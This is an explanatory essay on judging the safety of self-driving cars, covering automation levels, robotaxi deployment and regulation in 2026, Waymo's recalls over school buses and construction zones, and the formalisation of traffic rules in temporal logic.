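# Making driving judgement checkable: formal rules, safety cases and justified trust in self-driving vehicles

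## What a self-driving system does and who must be convinced that it is safe

A self-driving car does all of its own driving, at least in some conditions, with no person watching the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system (ADS). In late 2026 companies in the United States and China run thousands of these cars as taxis, many with an empty driver's seat. A company that sends one out has to convince itself, and eventually other people, that the car drives well enough. Traffic law and engineering requirements help only partly, because much of what makes a driver good (when to wave someone through, how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist) appears in neither.

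### Automation and assistance

The usual vocabulary comes from standard J3016 of SAE International, an engineering society. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 1 a system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both. At both levels the system only assists a human driver, who must watch the road throughout and correct the system without waiting for a warning. The standard applies the term ADS to levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them.

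A level 2 car and a car with an ADS can look the same from the pavement, but their designs give the person inside different roles. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2018), a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. The maker of an assistance system, unlike the maker of an ADS, can therefore count on a human to notice what the software misses, at least in principle.

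Nearly every ADS is designed to work only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and other conditions, which together make up its operational design domain (ODD). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin's summary of the UN's draft regulation on these vehicles, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other traffic the car will meet. A regulator may permit less than the ODD covers. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, began taking passengers onto Californian freeways in November 2025. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from them (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure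 on US Route 101. As the closure shows, keeping to an ODD is harder than writing one down, because roadworks can put a stretch of road outside it from one day to the next and the car has to detect the change.

When an ADS cannot continue the trip, because a sensor has failed or conditions are outside the ODD, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. Who brings it there depends on the level. At level 3 the system asks a person in the car to take over and, under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), can keep driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. At levels 4 and 5 the ADS must be able to reach the minimal risk condition itself, which makes an empty driver's seat possible. A stable state is not always safe, because the car may have stopped in a live lane rather than on the hard shoulder. Stopping in the middle of the road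 is among the odd behaviours that the head of the US road safety regulator acknowledged in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

People still support self-driving cars remotely. SAE's 2021 revision added separate terms for two kinds of remote support, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In remote assistance, a person in an operations centre gives the car information or advice, for instance by confirming that it may pass a broken-down lorry, while the ADS goes on driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. A remote assistant does not watch every car continuously, so the car still counts as driving itself. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nevertheless told Sataua, "It is not autonomous driving," citing the number of people behind the scenes. His objection is compatible with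 the taxonomy, but anyone assessing the safety of a robotaxi service has to look at the remote staff as well as the car.

### One left turn, two designs

A self-driving car is waiting to turn left at a junction, in a country that drives on the right, with a green light but no green arrow. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn because no signal stops the oncoming traffic. In the traditional modular design, four stages of software run one after another to handle the turn, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

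The first stage, perception, turns the raw output of cameras, radar and, on many robotaxis, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Suppose the list includes an oncoming car 70 metres away at 50 km/h, a van facing the junction from the other side, and a pedestrian at the kerb of the street the self-driving car is about to enter. A good perception stage also records the part of the road hidden behind the van, because a motorcycle may be there.

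Prediction then estimates what each of these will do over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures, each with a probability. The oncoming driver will most likely hold a steady speed, but may accelerate if the light turns yellow. The pedestrian may step out or keep looking at a phone.

Planning chooses a path and a speed, and an example with invented but ordinary numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose the car must travel 18 metres from a standstill to clear the oncoming lane, and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Distance is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so the crossing takes √(2 × 18 / 2), or about 4.2 seconds. The oncoming car, travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), arrives after about 5.0 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.8 seconds. If perception has underestimated its speed and the true figure is 60 km/h, it arrives after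 4.2 seconds and there is no margin. The planner also has to allow for the pedestrian, who might step out and force the car to stop halfway across, in the path of oncoming traffic. A driver making this turn has a duty to yield to oncoming vehicles, but the designers have to decide how many seconds of margin count as yielding.

Control, the last stage, turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects for a wet road or a full load of passengers.

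This layout lets engineers trace a mistake to the stage that caused it. If the car pulled out too late, they can check the recorded outputs to see whether perception missed the oncoming car, prediction wrongly expected it to slow down, or the planner accepted too small a gap. The drawback is that each stage passes on only what its designers thought to represent. If the list of objects has no way to record that another driver is creeping forward impatiently, the planner never receives that information.

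An end-to-end learned system replaces the four stages with one trained model, a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or the steering and pedal commands directly. Engineers train the network on a great deal of recorded human driving, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its output resembles what the human drivers did, so nobody writes the rule for the left turn. Recordings contain few near-collisions, so a second phase called reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model drives in simulation, a scoring rule rates the results, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The Chinese operator Pony AI describes this kind of training in a stock-exchange filing, *內幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The company says that pre-training supplies the basic skills and that only reinforcement learning takes the software past the limits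 of human driving data. The filing is addressed to investors and gives no test results for this claim.

With such a model, no line of code specifies the margin of 0.8 seconds. Engineers can learn which gaps the model accepts by running it through thousands of simulated turns, but they cannot find the threshold by inspecting its weights. Many real systems fall between the two designs. A developer may train one large model and still have it output the objects it has detected, or may add a separate, hand-written check that can reject a path the model proposes.

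### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's report. State data support the order of magnitude. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. The service had reached 14 cities by then, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and the news site Semafor reported that it wants five times as many within 14 months, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

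The other American operators are much smaller. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor. In one week of October Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, Texas, but Waymo was still driving about seven times as many across the country, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla's newest vehicle, the two-seat Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It runs in Austin and Dallas and will start in Miami on 10 December. Amazon's Zoox, whose cars also lack a steering wheel, has carried passengers free of charge in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025.

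The largest robotaxi operators in China are Apollo Go, Pony AI and WeRide. Apollo Go belongs to the search company Baidu. 杨's account of Baidu's results, *百度Q3财报* (2026), reports that Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. In some of those cities, including London, it is still running road tests. Pony AI counted 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) puts WeRide's fleet at more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July.

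These counts differ in date and in what they include, so a ranking based on them would be unreliable, but the number of robotaxis is clearly growing. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 in China and the United States together in 2025, more than double the year before, and Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide alone now report more than 8,500 worldwide.

### Who needs convincing, and what they can see

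The developer's own release board must be convinced first. These are the managers and engineers who decide whether a new version of the software may go on the road. They can see nearly everything, including logs of every drive, simulation results, near misses, calls to remote assistance and the list of unfixed faults, which is more than any outside party can see. But they also have a stronger reason than any outsider to interpret the evidence favourably, because they answer to a company that wants to grow.

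Regulators see what the law entitles them to ask for, and may see it late, while the public often sees less. In the autumn of 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, asked Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab. Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version contains no information. Companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect, but a blank document lets outsiders confirm only that a regulator is examining the vehicle.

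Courts get involved after somebody has been hurt. They can compel a company to hand over its records, so they can learn a lot about one crash but little about the fleet. Insurers see less of each crash, but they see claims from many cars and use them to set premiums. Pony AI says in its filing that insuring its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. An insurer loses money if it is wrong, so the figure has some weight as outside evidence. But premiums also depend on repair costs, the terms of the cover and how badly the insurer wants the customer, so the discount can't be converted into a crash rate.

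Passengers can judge how comfortable a ride is, but they learn little from it about rare events. They can also read the company's published safety record. Waymo, for example, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limitations, because riders could then base their trust on what the cars can do.

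Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers never chose to take part. Self-driving cars put them at risk even when empty, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles with nobody aboard. What these people can learn depends on what companies must disclose, which in the United States is little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, complained in 2026 that most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars cover, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate. According to ABC News, there is also no clear standard for which incidents to report. Advocacy groups that try to speak for bystanders face the same lack of information. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said of Zoox's plans that "there really was no data behind the promises".

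### Approval before sale and self-certification

Countries differ on when the authorities examine a vehicle. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, puts it on sale, and answers to the regulator, NHTSA, afterwards if NHTSA has doubts. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, describes the agency as the "cop on the beat".

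The Cybercab shows how the American arrangement works. Tesla certified the car itself and began commercial service in Austin with a small number of them on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. Such decisions are open to question because most of the standards were written for cars with human drivers, and a proposed rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending at the end of July. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which petitioned NHTSA first and got its approval in July. Zoox still needed state and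 local permission before it could charge for rides.

Both the audit and the petition concern the vehicle more than the driving. Sidley Austin's spring 2026 survey found no federal regulation in the United States specifically for an ADS, so a manufacturer could certify a vehicle's brakes and lights without certifying how its software behaves at a left turn. States fill part of the gap with permits, and they can withdraw permission, as California did with its freeway ban.

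On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulation for vehicles with an ADS. It does not cover assistance systems, and officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Parties to the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one member country can be sold in another without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. Sidley expected that the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text into law, though it might still influence what US regulators regard as credible evidence.

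The draft that Sidley Austin examined sets few numerical requirements. For instance, it requires that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", but the manufacturer must work out what that means when there is a five-second gap in oncoming traffic and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The manufacturer therefore needs a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check whether a given drive meets it. It also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

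## Driving judgement and why it has to be made checkable

A manufacturer has to specify how the car behaves. Some behaviour is easy to write down, such as the distance in which the car must stop from 50 km/h. Behaviour around a parked ambulance is much harder to specify because it requires driving judgement. This means choosing well where the written rules are vague, conflict or do not cover the situation.

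Judgement differs from vehicle control, which is the skill of making the car go where the driver intends, such as holding a lane in a crosswind. It also differs from plain rule-following, which is obeying a clear rule where it clearly applies, such as stopping for a red light at an empty junction. A driver can see well and control the car well but still make a bad choice. In May 2026 Waymo told the US regulator that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In such a case the sensors detect the water and the brakes work, but the software chooses the wrong action.

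The definition leaves open what "choosing well" means. It also suggests that judgement and rule-following are easier to separate than they were for Waymo's cars in 2025 and 2026.

### Five situations that test the definition

In the United States, a driver approaching a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out must generally stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm goes in. The rule is clear, so by the definition a driver needs hardly any judgement to obey it. Waymo's cars still broke it repeatedly in autumn 2025.

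Waymo explained the cause in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its ADS to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the ADS could classify the car as blocking the bus and would then drive on to clear the path. A human driver knows that a bus driver who is letting children off is not waiting for anyone to move. So following even a clear rule takes judgement, because the driver has to recognise that it applies and that it outranks another rule.

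In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

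The school districts counted more illegal passings. Austin's district documented 19, including one while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025), and Atlanta's schools knew of at least six (The Truth About Cars, *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*). The Austin district also told NHTSA of five incidents in November, after Waymo had said that it had updated the software to resolve the problem, and wanted the cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, but that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

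When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the driver faces two conflicting instructions. Traffic law usually gives the officer priority, so choosing between them is a matter of following a rule. The driver needs judgement to read the scene, such as telling an officer from a man hailing a taxi, or working out whether a gesture is meant for this lane or the next one.

In May 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. It and another car then collided at low speed, with no reported injuries, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). A driver can go at a stop sign once there is a gap in traffic, but a gap is not enough when police are controlling the junction. On 20 November Waymo announced a recall because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals.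 It had corrected the software before it filed the notice, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Emergency scenes combine several of these difficulties, since hoses, parked fire engines and shouted instructions can all change how the road may be used. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. It warned that a car that cannot deal safely with first responders "is a danger to the general public", in a statement quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, explained in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

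When a power cut disables a traffic light, California tells drivers to treat it as a stop sign, but that rule is of limited help at a wide junction where the cross traffic is not taking turns. Around the end of 2025, a blackout darkened signals across part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan raised the episode at a congressional hearing on 13 January and asked for more data on unexpected stoppages and how they affect first responders. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car, but if dozens of cars stop at once in the same few streets, they can block an ambulance. Whether one car has chosen well may therefore depend on what the rest of its fleet is doing. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city's mayor, Daniel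 Lurie, backed a federal bill to rein in self-driving cars, especially around first responders, after traffic jams on 4 July added to the complaints.

A row of cones can close a lane without any text, and the gaps are often wide enough for a car, so the driver has to infer where the closed area begins and ends. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Only the second cause is a failure to choose well between competing demands. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, changed the software to rank construction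 zones higher, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The remedy did not work. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) describes how, on 6 November, a car also tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 while workers cleared crash debris. When California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles pointed out that the incidents had happened after May's restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that the cars on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway rides in its other cities too. On 20 November it issued another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. So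 far the only remedy is to keep them off freeways. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the department evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### From a driving test to a stated requirement

That demand for evidence rests on an argument that applies to any ADS:

1. People can get a licence after a short test because examiners presume that candidates share ordinary human competence.
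2. Nobody can presume that competence in an ADS, whose errors differ from ours and repeat across a fleet.
3. The developer must therefore show that the ADS is competent.
4. Showing it requires a stated requirement to compare the driving with.

A British practical driving test involves about 40 minutes on the road, and the examiner will probably not see the candidate deal with a flood, a blackout or a police roadblock. She can still pass the candidate, because someone who has lived among other people for 17 years can be presumed to recognise a child, understand an officer's raised hand and not want to die in a crash. The presumption is imperfect, since new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Many places therefore require a period of supervised practice or restrict night driving for the first months, but these measures only supplement a competence that the authorities still mostly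 assume.

Waymo's record is good evidence that the presumption fails for an ADS. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but usually because they are impatient or inattentive. Hardly anyone stops for the bus and then drives on to make way for it. The same offence can have different causes, and the cause determines where the next mistake will occur. An examiner can roughly predict what else an inattentive person will get wrong, but can't do the same for a program that confuses a stopped bus with a blocked one.

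Repeating a fault across a fleet does not by itself make the fleet worse on average. A single release put the fault into 3,067 cars, but the same number of human drivers with the same error rate would pass as many buses. Shared software does make the cars fail together, so hesitation by individual cars can block a whole district. A release can also remove an ability that the cars had the day before, whereas qualified human drivers do not forget overnight what a stop arm means. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses existed before August 2025 and caused this trouble only after engineers changed the prediction method around it. Shared software also lets a company correct a fault quickly across the fleet. Waymo could update every affected car in 12 days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

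Requiring the developer to show competence before the cars carry passengers also depends on a moral premise, roughly that whoever exposes others to a risk owes them evidence that the risk is acceptable. American self-certification gives this premise less weight than type approval does. There is a serious argument for that, because if the cars already crash less than people do, each month spent waiting for better evidence leads to avoidable deaths. But somebody has to show that the cars crash less, so the developer still has a duty to provide evidence, and the argument affects only how much to ask for and when.

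A drive passes or fails only against a stated standard. NHTSA faced this problem when it investigated the school-bus incidents. In its letter to Waymo of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA first defines the behaviour under investigation, which ranges from passing a bus that has begun to extend its stop arm to passing at any time while the arm is out. It then asks what criteria the ADS, or a remote assistant, uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped bus. Without such definitions, even the counts are hard to compare. Waymo's 12 are citations that it traced to one fault, whereas Austin's 19 are passings that the district recorded, whatever their cause. Morrison wants the behavioural tests that NHTSA is planning to be objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

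### Outcomes, examples and unforeseen cases

Even so, one might think that a low crash rate is the only requirement worth stating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Unlike a rulebook, a crash rate also includes the effects of mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule against.

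A crash count would have missed nearly everything described above, however. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, so neither would appear in it. The same is true of cars that block emergency crews, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*. A small number of incidents without a crash is weak evidence of safety, even if nobody was harmed. If each illegal passing carried a 1 in 50 chance of injuring a child, which would be a terrible risk, 19 passings would still end without any injury about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 19 is 0.68). Crash figures also come late, and they partly describe software that the company has since replaced, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua. And "fewer crashes than human drivers" is itself a stated requirement, for which someone has to decide which crashes and which drivers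 count, so the objection is really about how detailed requirements should be.

Another objection is that good judgement can perhaps be taught only through examples, not through written statements. Learner drivers develop it by watching other drivers, practising and being corrected, without ever being given a specification of it. End-to-end models learn from recorded driving in a loosely similar way.

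That may well be true of how a car acquires judgement. Stated requirements are meant to let other people check whether the car has acquired it, and the software doesn't need to contain written rules for them to do so. The requirement could even consist of examples. Experienced drivers could mark which responses are acceptable in each of a thousand recorded situations, and a regulator could demand that the car give an acceptable response in 990 of them. Anyone could check that, although people could infer little from the result about situations unlike the thousand. Learning from human examples has its own weakness, because the recordings may include people driving past stopped school buses.

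The deepest objection to written rules is that they always leave unforeseen cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known version in his 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, where he imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly bans ordinary cars, but it is much less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of rules open texture. He thought better drafting could not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to the 1958 essay that even the core depends on what a rule is for. If veterans wanted to put a working wartime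 truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it would certainly be a vehicle, but it is not clear that the rule is aimed at it.

The rule "Never enter a lane closed by cones" has the same problem. It is wrong when an officer directs traffic into the coned lane, and it doesn't settle whether a single cone blown into the road by the wind closes the lane. Specification writers can add exceptions for both cases, but the exceptions also contain general words, such as "officer" and "directs", and it will sometimes be unclear whether those apply. No finite specification will capture all of good driving, so Hart's point limits what a manufacturer can promise.

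Checkable rules cover more cases than they seem to, though. Most of Waymo's failures were clear cases. The stop arm was out, or the lane was closed and people were working in it, and a modest, checkable requirement would have classed the car's behaviour as wrong. For doubtful cases, Tsipursky proposes a different kind of requirement. The manufacturer would have to show that the car recognises when its ordinary rules no longer apply, that it then falls back on a safe default, and that people with proper authority can override it. This is sensible, but the difficulty is then choosing the default, because the obvious one is to stop, and stopping was the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

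In Hart's account, courts settle doubtful cases one at a time, with each ruling guiding the next, and recalls work a little like that. Waymo's software now ranks staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of its way, but the company corrected that order only after its cars were already driving past children. The more of these cases a developer works through in advance, the fewer it has to learn about from outsiders such as school districts.

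### Five grades of checkability

How strictly a requirement can be checked depends on how precisely it is written and what evidence is available. The requirement to stay stopped for a school bus can illustrate each of five grades of strictness.

| Grade | How someone checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Engineers prove mathematically that a model of the planner never moves the car while its input shows an extended stop arm | Perception may miss the arm, or the model may differ from the real software |
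| Monitored by machine | A program searches every recorded drive for movement past an extended stop arm | The program finds a violation only once it has happened, and only if the recording shows the arm |
| Tested in scenarios | Testers stage or simulate bus stops and note whether the car stays put | The car may fail in a situation that nobody staged |
| Measured by outcomes | Analysts compare injuries around school buses, per million miles, with those that human drivers cause | Rare injuries take a long time to show up in the figures |
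| Argued before a reviewer | The developer explains why the car's behaviour around buses is acceptable, and a reviewer looks for holes in the explanation | The reviewer may lack information, or may simply be wrong |

Proof and machine monitoring need a requirement in exact terms, which is one reason researchers translate traffic law into formal logic. Argument before a reviewer is the least exact of the five, but it can address questions that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether a fleet should keep driving through a blackout. It is also needed to decide whether a requirement is the right one. A valid proof in the summer of 2025 that Waymo's cars always cleared the path of a priority vehicle would not have stopped them from driving past the school buses.

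## Traffic law written in formal logic

Researchers mostly use temporal logic to make traffic rules exact enough for a program to check. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic to statements that are true at some moments and false at others. Translating a rule shows researchers which parts are already exact and which parts drivers and courts have had to interpret.

### Always, eventually, until

A recorded drive is a series of snapshots, perhaps ten a second. In each snapshot a simple statement such as "the stop arm is out" is either true or false, and ordinary logic combines such statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other snapshots:

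- "Always p" means that p is true in every snapshot from now to the end of the recording.
- "Eventually p" means that p is true in at least one of them.
- "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and p is true in every snapshot before that.
- "Once p" looks backwards, and means that p is true now or was true earlier.

Linear temporal logic deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds, so it can also express "eventually within 3 seconds" or "once in the last 3 seconds".

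Rule 171 of the British Highway Code tells drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap before moving off. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) writes this rule with two uses of "until". The car stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters the junction. Because "p until q" is true only if q happens at some point, the formula also requires the car to enter the junction eventually, which Rule 171 does not. The formula doesn't define a safe gap. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) notes that the gap's size depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

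### The safe-distance rule, step by step

German law says that a driver behind another vehicle must "as a rule" keep a "sufficient distance" to be able to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this sentence into a formula. A first attempt might be:

*Always: if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the car keeps a safe distance from it.*

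Each phrase needs a definition. Maierhofer and colleagues define a vehicle as "ahead" if its rear bumper is beyond the car's front bumper. Two vehicles are in the "same lane" if they occupy any lane in common, so a van with one wheel over the marking counts as in both lanes. The car must keep its distance from every such vehicle within sensor range, not only the nearest. They calculate the "safe distance" with a formula based on speeds, braking and reaction time.

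The first attempt goes wrong when a van cuts in. The driver behind is suddenly too close and has broken the rule without doing anything. The words "as a rule" suggest that the law has exceptions, but the sentence doesn't list them. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore give the car a fixed time, t_c, to restore the distance. They count from the start of the cut-in, which they identify as the snapshot in which the van is cutting in but was not doing so in the snapshot before. The rule becomes:

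*Always: if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it is not the case that once in the last t_c seconds it began to cut in, the car keeps a safe distance from it.*

Suppose t_c is 3 seconds, and a van cuts in so closely that the car behind needs several seconds to drop back. With invented distances, a monitor would judge the drive like this:

| Seconds since the cut-in began | Gap | Safe distance | Verdict with t_c = 3 | Verdict with t_c = 5 |
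|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 m | 30 m | exempt | exempt |
| 3 | 22 m | 30 m | exempt | exempt |
| 4 | 27 m | 30 m | broken | exempt |
| 6 | 31 m | 30 m | met | met |

The same drive breaks the law with one value of t_c and obeys it with the other, and the statute specifies neither. It also does not specify when a cut-in begins (when the van's wheel touches the line or when the van starts to drift) or what the car behind must do in the meantime. The formula imposes no requirement during the exempt seconds, so a car that accelerated towards the van for the first second would not break this particular rule. The exemption applies only when another vehicle cuts in, not when the car itself changes lanes into a short gap.

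### Robustness

Recording only that a drive broke a rule treats a gap 3 metres too short like one 20 metres too short. Robustness is the margin by which a drive meets or breaks a rule, positive if it meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed, can supply this number.

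If the speed limit is 50 km/h and a car's measured speeds are 46, 49 and 52 km/h, the margins are 4, 1 and −2 km/h. "Always" takes the smallest margin, because the rule must hold at every moment, so the robustness of the drive is −2 km/h. "Eventually" takes the largest, because the rule has to hold at only one moment. Similarly, "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger.

A developer can use this number to find drives that barely passed, which a yes-or-no monitor would miss. But it doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a car that drives at 52 km/h for a second gets the same −2 as one that does so for an hour. It also mixes units when a formula covers both speed and distance, so someone has to decide how many metres short of the required gap are as bad as 1 km/h of speeding.

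### Formalised traffic codes

Early work aimed to prove that a car would obey traffic rules. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff treated motorway rules from the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, as requirements for the car. They argued that a car proven to always satisfy these rules could not be held responsible for a collision. This overstates the law. In the Netherlands, for example, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a cyclist is liable unless the owner can prove force majeure, even if the driver broke no traffic rule.

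In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first wrote the rules with terms such as "safe distance" left undefined, then replaced each term with a condition on positions, speeds and accelerations. Isabelle checked the accompanying proofs and generated the monitoring code. This rules out a monitor that computes something other than the definition. Isabelle can't check whether the definition matches what the law means by "safe", which is a legal question.

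In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll formalized German traffic rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, looked for exceptions elsewhere in the code, and added to the premise the condition that none of them applied. The ban on passing on the right, for example, gained exceptions for exit lanes, acceleration lanes and dense traffic, and another that applies inside towns. They then had to define the terms. Rizaldi's group had defined overtaking as changing lanes, passing and returning, but a German court had ruled in 1968 that passing alone is enough. The law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and the only figure Esterle and colleagues found for this, 10 km/h, came from a ruling about trucks, which they applied to cars. They found no figure for "dense traffic" and chose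 eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

Maierhofer and colleagues drew on more legal sources for motorways, including court decisions and advice from lawyers. They wrote each rule in exact German or English sentences before translating it into logic, so that a lawyer could check their interpretation without knowing the notation. The rules cover, for example, unnecessary braking and forming an emergency lane in a traffic jam. The team applied them to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the approach in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* to junctions with traffic lights, with signs only, and with neither.

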